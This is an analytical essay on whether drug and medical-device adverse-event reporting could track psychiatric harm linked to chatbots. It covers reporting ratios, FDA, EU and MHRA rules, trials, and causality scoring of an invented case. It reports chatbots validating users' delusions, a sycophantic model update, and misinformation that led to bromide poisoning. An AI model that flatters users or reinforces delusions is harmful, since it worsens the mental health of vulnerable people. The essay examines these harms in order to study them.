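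The ratios also depend on reports unrelated to suicide. If 800 more users of product A reported nausea, suicidal thoughts would appear in 20 of 1,000 reports and the proportional reporting ratio would fall from 10 to 2, even though the number of people with suicidal thoughts had not changed. The reason people take a medicine affects the ratios too. An antidepressant will have many reports of suicidal thoughts partly because its users have depression.

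For these reasons, *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir*, which used the method on two COVID-19 treatments, calls it exploratory. A regulator can use a high ratio to decide what to investigate next. Every quarter, the FDA publishes a list of potential signals that its staff are still evaluating.

### Too few reports, and sometimes too many

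The standard estimate of under-reporting is 20 years old. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions, for example among hospital patients, and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and it was 85% for particular combinations of a drug and a serious reaction.

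The number of reports can't be reliably converted into the true number of reactions, because estimates of under-reporting vary too much. If 6% of reactions are reported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports, but the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% under-reporting, which gives multipliers from under 6 to 50. Newer work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and notes that it may differ between drugs and between serious and non-serious reactions. Reporting rates vary widely even for life-threatening skin reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of one such reaction reached the national programme, and a single-centre Australian study in which about 72% of 81 patients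 had a report.

Under-reporting distorts the ratios only when some events are more likely to be reported than others, such as when doctors report reactions to a new drug more readily than reactions to an old one. If every kind of event had a 6% chance of being reported for every product, product A's proportional reporting ratio would still be 10.

Health professionals' knowledge and attitudes remain the main influences on underreporting of side effects, according to *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023). *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) pooled five studies of an education session combined with a reminder card and a report form, and found that the combination tripled the number of reports. The review rates this evidence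 as low-certainty, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 6 times as many reports. None of its 15 studies counted false reports, so it is unclear how much of the increase was useful.

The reports that do arrive often lack details. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* puts overall completeness at 30% in the Canadian and US databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one, though the databases didn't all have the same fields.

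Publicity can cause the opposite problem, an increase in reports after a lawsuit, a news story or an official warning. The international standard calls this "stimulated reporting". New Zealand had an extreme case after 2007, when the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. The national reporting centre had received 14 reports about the medicine in 30 years and then received more than 1,400 in 18 months. Reports increased after television coverage, especially reports of the symptoms it had mentioned.

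Some of those people may well have reacted badly to the new tablets, and publicity can also prompt people to report real harms they would otherwise not have reported, so EMA treats stimulated reports as ordinary spontaneous reports. But they can mislead an analyst. If a news story prompted 20 more users of product A to report suicidal thoughts they had already had, product A's proportional reporting ratio would rise from 10 to 18 without any new harm. A reporting scheme for chatbots that opened today would begin during such a surge, with most of the publicity about one product, ChatGPT.

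### Three psychiatric signals

Regulators have dealt with suspected psychiatric harm from medicines several times, and reports played a different part in each case.

For example, reports raised the question of whether antidepressants can cause suicidal thoughts, but could not settle it. In 1990, doctors in Boston described six adults who had developed intense suicidal thoughts while taking fluoxetine (Prozac). The next year, an FDA advisory committee found no credible evidence that antidepressants caused such thoughts. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, and a case report can't show what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

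In 2003, data from trials of paroxetine in children again raised the question of whether antidepressants can cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The company had coded some suicidal events in those trials as "emotional lability", which made them hard to find. The FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the events from these and other trials without knowing whether each child had received a drug or a placebo. It then pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. None died by suicide. Patients were assigned to the drug or placebo at random, so the severity of depression should have been similar in both groups.

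In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. Researchers still dispute whether the warning did more harm than good by discouraging treatment. An effect of two extra cases in every hundred patients already at risk would be very hard to recognise from spontaneous reports alone.

Reports had more influence on the regulation of montelukast, a medicine for asthma and hay fever. The FDA began investigating it in 2008 after reports of suicide and other psychiatric events, and added these events to the label's precautions in 2009. Reports continued, and by May 2019 the agency had identified 82 suicides in its database among people who had taken the drug. It also compared montelukast with inhaled steroids in insurance records and found no increased risk of self-harm or of hospital treatment for depression, but it still ordered a boxed warning in March 2020.

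The decision makes more sense as a judgement about the consequences of being wrong. People with mild hay fever can take other medicines, so the FDA advised against montelukast for them unless those had failed. The comparison also had gaps, because insurance records often miss nightmares or agitation that never lead to treatment, and the early trials had not been designed to look for psychiatric events. Even so, the reports never showed how often montelukast causes psychiatric harm.

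Evidence on the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, which include Wegovy, led the FDA to remove a warning. The labels of the weight-loss versions had mentioned suicidal thoughts from the start, because of events seen with older weight-loss medicines. In July 2023 the FDA began to investigate after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a Reuters count of only 265 such reports since 2010.

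The FDA's first review of the trials found no link between GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but each trial had so few suicidal events that the estimate was very uncertain. The FDA therefore combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression or psychosis. It also used insurance records to compare about 1.16 million people with diabetes starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting another diabetes medicine, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. The FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove the warning on January 13, 2026. The EU's drug safety committee had concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link.

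This is strong evidence about the average patient, but it is weaker for people with a serious psychiatric history because several of the large weight-loss trials excluded them. The investigation took two and a half years from the first alarm to the label decision, and was possible only because the FDA could count people who took the drugs and were not harmed.

### Applying the system to chatbots

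Some of the drug rules would transfer easily to chatbots. Under the international standard, a company must treat a case it learns of through a lawsuit as a spontaneous report. If ChatGPT had been a medicine, the Raine family's complaint would have identified a patient, a reporter, a product and a death, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell a regulator. It could have reported the death and still denied that the chatbot caused it, because under the US rule a report is not an admission. Under the same rule, companies are to replace the patient's name with a code.

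The duty to look for cases is harder to apply to chatbots. Drug companies should regularly screen for adverse events on the websites, apps and chat rooms they control. A chatbot operator would have to screen its users' conversations. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, while EudraVigilance receives about 1.8 million reports a year. Most of these users' conversations wouldn't qualify as valid serious reports, because they don't show what happened to the user afterwards. EMA also says that a username alone doesn't establish that a real patient exists.

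The US form has fields for the dose, the dates of treatment, whether the event eased when the patient stopped or took less, and whether it returned when the patient started again. A chatbot has no fixed dose. An operator can count hours or messages, but an hour spent on a school essay is hardly the same exposure as an hour spent on a user's belief that the chatbot is conscious. A user can stop and restart, so the dates are worth recording, although how much anyone can infer from them about cause in a single case is a separate question.

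The form also asks for a lot number, which identifies the batch a tablet came from. The nearest equivalent for conversational AI is the model version, which can change from week to week without the user noticing. OpenAI withdrew the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, so a company with a 15-day deadline could have sent its first report about the update after it was gone. The report would still have been useful, since the same fault could return in a later model, but only if it recorded the version used.

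Most chatbots also lack an approved label. The exceptions are any that count as medical devices, which have separate reporting rules. Without a label there is no agreed list of expected events, so the drug rule, read literally, would make every serious event unexpected and therefore urgent, even the thousandth report of the same kind of delusion.

A chatbot also has no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a medicine knows that the patient is taking it, and usually why. Pharmacies and insurers record it too, and the FDA used those records to find the 2.2 million people in its GLP-1 comparison. Nobody outside the operator has a comparable record of chatbot use, and the Danish psychiatric notes seldom mentioned it.

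Disproportionality analysis would be the hardest part to copy, because no shared database collects reports on all chatbots in a standard vocabulary. Delusions appeared in 55% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, but there is no similar collection for other products to compare with that figure. The comparison also needs reports of minor problems, which few people would send to a support group. Even with a complete database of chatbot reports, if every chatbot encouraged delusions equally, each would have a proportional reporting ratio of about 1, and the software would flag none of them.

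## When does a chatbot fall under medical device reporting?

Companies that sell medical devices must report serious harm to regulators in the US, the UK and the EU, and software can be a medical device. Whether a chatbot is one depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, not on what people say to it. If someone had the same conversation about suicide with two companies' chatbots, both built on the same language model, only one company might have to report any serious harm that followed.

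### Intended purpose

US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA applied this test to mental health software for a meeting of its outside advisers in November 2025. The definition in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers digital products for any psychiatric condition, including those that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals. The EU's Medical Device Regulation and the UK's device regulations list similar medical purposes. EU law defines the intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

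A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression is selling a medical device, but a general assistant usually isn't one, even if thousands of people with depression regularly talk to it. The preamble to the EU regulation excludes general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it.

Congress also excluded wellness software from the device definition if it is "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software that meets the definition, and it recently loosened its guidance on wellness products. The EU preamble has a comparable exclusion for lifestyle and well-being software.

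| What the company advertises (invented examples) | Likely status in the US | Device reporting |
|---|---|---|
| "Treats moderate depression" | Medical device | Yes |
| "Helps you unwind and build better habits" | Wellness product | No |
| "A friend who is always awake" | Companion chatbot, usually not a device | No |
| "Ask it anything" | General-purpose chatbot, usually not a device | No |

A disclaimer doesn't always protect a company in the US. Under the FDA's regulation on intended use, the agency can consider advertising, statements by the company's representatives, and whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. The FDA has not pursued the argument that this makes a general-purpose chatbot a device, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots remain outside the agency's purview. Someone could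 make that argument because OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but a user who mentions suicide to a chatbot isn't necessarily using it as a treatment.

Speakers at the November 2025 meeting disagreed about the boundary between wellness products and medical devices, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The psychologist Thomas Hull defended Ash, Slingshot AI's consumer app for help with stress and relationships. He said the app repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them, and argued that such products are low-risk and don't need prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

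Hull's argument is reasonable about approval, because requiring a clinical trial for every app that gives advice about stress would be a heavy burden. Zuckerman's point is stronger for reporting, because a report concerns what happened to a user, and users of wellness apps can end up in hospital too. Current law ties reporting to approval, so a company that words its advertising carefully avoids both the review before sale and the duty to report afterwards.

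### What device manufacturers must report

Once a chatbot counts as a medical device, its risk class makes little difference to reporting. The Congressional Research Service lists adverse event reporting among the general controls that apply to all devices, including low-risk ones that reach the market without FDA review.

The deadlines come from Part 803 of the FDA's device regulations, Article 87 of the EU regulation, and the rules on monitoring after sale that have applied in Great Britain since 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

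| Event | US manufacturer | EU or British manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the company must act to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 30 days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Near miss | 30 days, if a malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury were it to recur | 15 days, if the event might have led to death or serious harm |

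The definitions matter more than the deadlines. In a hypothetical case, a man uses a prescription chatbot for depression. Over a week, it agrees with his growing belief that his neighbours are spying on him, and he then spends ten days in a psychiatric ward.

Under the drug rules, the hospital stay alone would make this a serious event. The US device rule defines serious injury more narrowly, as an injury or illness that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such harm. A hospital stay isn't on the list, so the manufacturer would have to decide whether ten days of psychiatric care prevented permanent harm. The EU and British rules include a temporary serious deterioration in health, which fits the case much better.

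Unlike a US drug company, a US device manufacturer may consider the cause of a harm when deciding whether to report it. It must report when information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, including through poor design or a user's mistake. It need not report if a doctor or another person qualified to make a medical judgement reasonably concludes that the device played no part. This gives manufacturers a good deal of discretion in cases of psychiatric illness, because the patient was usually ill already and another explanation is nearly always available.

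In the EU, an event is an incident only if it involves a malfunction, a decline in performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer or an undesirable side effect. "Undesirable side effect" seems broad enough to cover a chatbot agreeing with a delusion, but staff might not recognise the conversation as an incident because the chatbot hasn't broken down the way an infusion pump does.

It can also be hard to tell when the reporting deadline starts. Under the US rule, the deadline generally runs from the day an employee becomes aware of a reportable event. The rule's drafters had in mind an employee who opens a letter or answers the phone, and it is unclear whether a company becomes aware when its software flags a conversation that nobody reads. The flags that the Raine family describes in its complaint would raise this problem if ChatGPT were a medical device.

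The FDA has long published device reports in a searchable public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A record usually includes the product, the type of event and a short narrative, so outsiders can read the manufacturer's account of what happened. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Hospitals have their own duty to report deaths and serious injuries, but it will seldom help with an app that a patient uses alone at home. As with drug reports, the entries can't show how often a device causes harm.

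### The UK regulator's report

The British rules took effect while the MHRA, which regulates devices as well as medicines, was working out how they should apply to mental health software. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), published on 1 August, covers apps, AI-powered assessments and virtual reality therapy. According to the report, harm from these products is hard to identify and classify because people use them remotely and the products affect them in complex ways.

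The first reason probably matters more for chatbots. A therapist may notice that a patient looks worse or has missed an appointment. But a patient who gets worse while using an app may stop opening it, and the company's data will look the same as if the patient had recovered and stopped using it.

The MHRA relied on a published review of clinical trials as evidence that harm goes unrecognised. It didn't say how many reports it had received from manufacturers, so its report doesn't show how much harm companies miss or fail to pass on once a product is on sale.

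In April 2025 the MHRA convened a working group of researchers, people with lived experience, National Health Service clinical and policy staff, and experts from NICE, which advises the health service on treatments. The agency then added examples of serious incidents in digital mental health to its guidance for software manufacturers. One is an incorrect AI assessment that leads to a misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment. Another is a fault in a virtual reality system that causes disorientation or anxiety, or worsens the symptoms being treated.

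The MHRA also says AI therapy chatbots can contribute to stigma and give dangerous responses, "such as enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions". This is useful to a manufacturer unsure whether a conversation can be an incident, because the chatbot doesn't have to malfunction, only respond in a way that makes a person's condition worse.

The MHRA's examples include neither mania nor dependence, and they don't show how much worse a user's mental state must become before the event is serious. The MHRA also doesn't explain how a company with no clinician in contact with its users would find out what happened to them. The duty to report applies only to manufacturers whose software is a device, so the warning about delusions doesn't bind operators of general-purpose chatbots, even though most of the known cases have involved those chatbots.

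### How trials record harm

Clinical trials should be the easiest place to find adverse events, since researchers know who used the product and contact them on a schedule. The review the MHRA relied on, *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023), started with 2,546 entries for mental and behavioural disorders in an international trial registry. After exclusions, 23 completed randomised trials of digital treatments remained, each with a published protocol and main results.

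Seven of the 23 trials never mentioned adverse events in any document. Six (26%) reported in their main results that adverse events had occurred, and another seven reported that there had been none. The MHRA cites the 26% as the share of trials that reported adverse events, which makes the record look somewhat worse than it was, because 13 of the 23 reported whether any had occurred. Two others stated that adverse events were "not applicable", which is odd for trials of treatments for mental illness.

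A report of no adverse events is reliable only if researchers looked for them carefully. Only nine trials defined an adverse event, and their definitions had little in common. Three used a checklist of symptoms, while one counted a worsening on the trial's main outcome measure. Only eight described how they monitored for events. Gómez Bergin and colleagues also found that, in trials that reported no adverse events, some of the reasons people dropped out could have counted as adverse events, including serious ones.

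Contact with staff seemed to affect whether researchers considered harm. Documents from six of the seven trials with in-person support mentioned adverse events, compared with only five of the eleven with remote support. These numbers are small, and the trials with more support didn't report more events. Still, a person using a chatbot alone is more like the patients with remote support.

The trials also tended to exclude the people at greatest risk. Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, note that 13 of the 23 screened out patients with more serious and lasting illness. They also think participants in online trials are unlikely to report adverse events unprompted, even when given a way to do so. They suggest that products could track users' symptoms and raise an alert when these cross a set threshold, though researchers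 would first have to test whether this works and whether users accept it.

Most of those 23 trials predate generative AI. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, by Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), covers 21 studies, from 2023 to 2025, of chatbots built specifically for mental health. None of the studies defined adverse events for such chatbots, and only two described a formal process for monitoring these events.

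One of the two studies tested a generative version of Woebot, a therapy chatbot. The researchers recorded potential events from the app and from session notes. They documented four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message about being hungover after drinking, but no serious harm. The other study tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Clinicians supervised its responses and corrected it 13 times, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice.

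The number of events recorded in a trial like Therabot's depends on how closely people supervise the conversations. If nobody had read them, the same trial might have recorded no events and looked safer. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that most of the other studies had no human monitoring while people used the chatbot, and conclude that crises and safety failures most likely went undetected. Five studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Commercial products are under-represented in the review, so some companies may monitor harm better than these studies suggest, but they haven't published the evidence.

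A manufacturer that enters the market after such a trial has little idea which events to expect or how often. Reports from ordinary use are therefore more valuable than they would be for a drug tested in large trials, but for the same reason the regulator has almost nothing to compare them with.

### The FDA's advisers and its discussion paper

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about monitoring after release. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by excluding broadly available generative AI tools from the discussion. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating adults with major depression who weren't in therapy.

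Committee members expected such a product to widen access to treatment, but they wanted strong surveillance because developers would keep changing the model. According to the minutes, they wanted monitoring for declining performance and signs of overuse, and clear ways for clinicians and patients to report adverse events. They also wanted the manufacturer to keep the product within its approved purpose. According to the FDA's shorter summary, they thought data collected after release should mirror the evidence from before release and track trends over time. For children and adolescents, they called for monitoring of adverse events in trials and everyday use.

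Several outside speakers went further. Leo Anthony Celi's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted manufacturers to let independent researchers test their models continuously.

Representatives of Healthsperien, a health policy consultancy, called for a national registry to track safety and long-term outcomes. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices, which would make them subject to device reporting regardless of what their makers advertised.

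The FDA next published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. The paper covers generative AI in all of medicine and is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action by itself and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be.

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible checks, including repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the product's output. Manufacturers could also watch for a decline in performance.

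Such checks could catch some problems sooner than case reports would. A benchmark run after each update might show within hours that a model had become more sycophantic, long before a family connected a hospital admission with a chatbot. But these checks examine the software's output and don't show what happened to the person using it. The reporting routes the committee requested for patients and clinicians would provide that information.

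The paper also doesn't resolve the question of intended purpose. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA also set aside the question of whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new authority. She adds that the agency has previously offered a similar exchange of early evidence for later monitoring, but in her experience has been reluctant to follow through.

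The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the agency to decide whether each function is a device before assessing its risk, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wanted monitoring requirements to rise with risk, without abrupt jumps between categories. It also objected to presuming that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, and said the FDA should look at how an output leads to a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews it.

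The Chamber's test is sensible, but it would put therapy chatbots among the riskier products. When a person in crisis talks to one at night, nobody reviews the reply before it affects them.

Patient advocate Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient told MedTech Dive in September that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring after sale because she thinks current standards are too loose. She also regards commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

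### Has the FDA authorised any such device?

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. At the November 2025 meeting, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, said that none of the agency's more than 1,200 authorised AI devices used generative AI for a mental health condition. By September the number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,500, and a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device of any kind.

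An announcement by the company UpDoc seems to contradict the spokesperson. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc said in June that the FDA had cleared its product, which UpDoc describes as the first software device with patient-facing large language models. Both statements could be true if the FDA cleared a function that it doesn't class as generative AI. In any case, UpDoc's software handles follow-up between medical visits, not psychotherapy.

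The FDA's public list of AI devices isn't enough to determine whether a chatbot falls under medical device reporting. In 2025 the FDA cautioned that the list was not comprehensive, because staff compiled it mainly by searching the summaries of authorised products for AI-related terms. It also said it would explore ways to tag devices that use large language models. A product's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the FDA hasn't authorised it.

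A generative AI therapy product can also be on sale without authorisation. Limbic's Unpacked provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, through phone calls with an AI voice agent. It is available in the US under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. Innolitics, a consultancy for device companies, expects Limbic to use the data to apply for authorisation later. It also infers from Unpacked's inclusion in the pilot that the FDA regards the product as a medical device.

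The exemption MedTech Dive describes is from authorisation before sale. Adverse event reporting is a general control for all devices, so Limbic would presumably still have to report a death or serious injury that Unpacked may have contributed to. If the person had the same conversation with ChatGPT, no device rule would require OpenAI to report the harm.

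## Can a report show that the chatbot caused the harm?

A report of a death or hospital admission records that harm followed the use of a chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of users, harm will often follow use by coincidence.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts the number of suicides worldwide at 727,000 in 2021, the latest year with estimates. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If they died by suicide at the world average rate, the number of deaths in a year would be

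900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 80,000

even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. That is about 1,500 deaths a week, and most of those people would have used ChatGPT in the week or so before they died. With the 1.2 billion users of November 2026, the yearly figure would be about 107,000.

The calculation assumes that the number of users stays constant all year, that the 2021 rate still holds, and that users resemble the world's population. None of these is quite true. Regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, and applying them to the same number of users would give from 36,000 to 104,000 deaths. The rates are also uncertain because WHO has good death registration data for only 86 of 183 countries. It relies on models for the rest, where about 61% of suicides occur.

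So a death after chatbot use is not in itself evidence that the chatbot contributed. But the calculation doesn't rule out harm either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, an increase far too small to notice in such a rough total. A 1% reduction would prevent about 800 deaths a year, but nobody could identify the people who survived because of it.

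The calculation also covers everyone who uses ChatGPT for any purpose. People who discuss suicide with it for months are a much smaller group, and their risk was presumably much higher to begin with. To judge whether their death rate is unusually high, an investigator would need the rate among similar people who don't use a chatbot.

### Rival explanations

People in distress may seek out chatbots. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the most common reason for use was companionship (20%), and another 18% of accounts mentioned emotional support or mental health. Many of these people were probably lonely or unwell before they started. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which those who depended more on chatbots also had more symptoms of depression.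 The students were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which came first.

Early illness can also increase chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk about them, and a chatbot is available at any hour. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a marked breakdown. A relative would see heavy chatbot use followed by psychosis whether the chatbot caused the illness or the early illness caused the heavy use. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

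The Vanderbilt hospital study, now published as *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, gives some support to this last account. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) classed the chatbot's apparent role as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and as a catalyst, bringing on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three. Most patients were in their first psychotic episode, yet 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. A first psychotic episode is therefore weak evidence that a person was well before using a chatbot.

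Other causes may be acting at the same time. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. They had found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months, in which the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a week-long history of cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia. The chatbot and an infection were both possible causes, and someone who saw only the chat log or only the hospital chart might have considered just one of them.

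Occasionally the cause is much clearer. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and had hallucinations after chatbot misinformation led him to replace table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic. Bromide poisoning explains his symptoms, so an investigator would mainly need to establish what the chatbot had told him. In most reported cases, the suspected cause is the conversation itself, which a blood test can't detect.

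### Two tools for judging a single case

Drug safety experts face the same problem and use causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely a product is to have caused an adverse event. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) lists the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale as the two most widely used methods.

The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and its collaborating centre in Sweden, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories. Four describe how likely it is that the drug caused the harm: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The other two are conditional, for cases awaiting more information, and unassessable, for cases where the information is too poor to judge.

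The Naranjo scale replaces this overall judgement with ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. The drug is rated a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, a possible cause if it is 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause if it is 0 or less.

An invented case shows how the scale might work. A 31-year-old accountant with no psychiatric history starts using a general-purpose chatbot for work. Seven weeks later he begins talking with it at night about physics, and it tells him his ideas are historic. Over the next month his use rises from one hour a day to seven, he hardly sleeps, and he becomes certain he has found a law that predicts the future. He also smokes cannabis at weekends. In hospital he has no phone, takes an antipsychotic, sleeps, and recovers within two weeks. Two months later he stops his medication and goes back to the chatbot, and the belief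 returns.

Two assessors might score his first episode and its return like this:

| Question | Evidence | Strict assessor | Generous assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports? | Detailed case reports exist, but their conclusions about cause are uncertain | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event come after exposure? | Yes | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | Yes, but he also had treatment and sleep | 0 | +1 |
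| 4. Did it return on restarting? | Yes, but he had also stopped his medication | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could other causes explain it? | Cannabis, or a psychotic illness that was starting anyway | −1 | 0 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Nobody tested this | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose? | His hours of use rose as the belief grew stronger | 0 | +1 |
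| 9. Had he reacted this way before? | No | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | A psychiatrist observed it | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 (possible) | 8 (probable) |

The strict assessor keeps more closely to the scoring instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs. An improvement earns no point if treatment of the underlying disease caused it, and an ambiguous return earns none either. On question 5, an assessor deducts a point only for something that could have caused the event by itself. A family history of bipolar disorder wouldn't count, because it is only a risk factor. Lack of sleep is harder to score, since the chatbot may have kept the man awake.

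Under the WHO-UMC system, the strict assessor would probably also choose "possible", because the timing fits but illness or cannabis could explain the episode. The generous assessor might choose "probable".

Real cases have the same ambiguities. The 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother relapsed when she had stopped her medication and was still using the chatbot, according to Abesadze and colleagues. Either stopping the medication or using the chatbot could explain the relapse, and a doctor could not reasonably ask her to use the chatbot again to find out which did.

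Naranjo, Busto and colleagues tested their scale for judging how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction on 63 published cases with six assessors (*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, 1981). Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was no higher than 0.40 between pairs of assessors without the scale and at least 0.69 with it. The assessors disagreed most about question 5, on whether something else could have caused the reaction, which is the most important question in nearly every psychiatric case.

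Other researchers have found less agreement between assessors. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45%, with a kappa of 0.17. The South African study *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the WHO-UMC system with a newer flowchart based on Naranjo's questions. Kappa was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system and only 0.27 for the flowchart, so a more explicit method doesn't always produce more agreement. Naranjo and colleagues also acknowledged that their assessors could agree and all be wrong, because no method can determine which events are truly drug reactions.

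Both tools are weakest when the patient has died or the harm is permanent. *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System* (Selvaraj, Chairez and colleagues, 2013) applied them to 37 cases of a rare and usually fatal lymphoma in people taking medicines for Crohn's disease. Every medicine was rated a "possible" cause under both tools, including antibiotics that nobody seriously suspected, partly because doctors can't see whether a lymphoma goes away when the patient stops the medicine and comes back when the patient restarts it. A suicide would lose points for the same reason, so it would usually score lower than a delusion that came and went with chatbot use, even though it is far worse.

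### What a chat log adds

A chat log contains the chatbot's exact words, usually with times, whereas a drug report can state the dose but has no record of what the drug did inside the patient. In the accountant's case, an assessor could use the log to check whether he or the chatbot first called his ideas historic, and whether his belief grew stronger before or after his hours of use increased.

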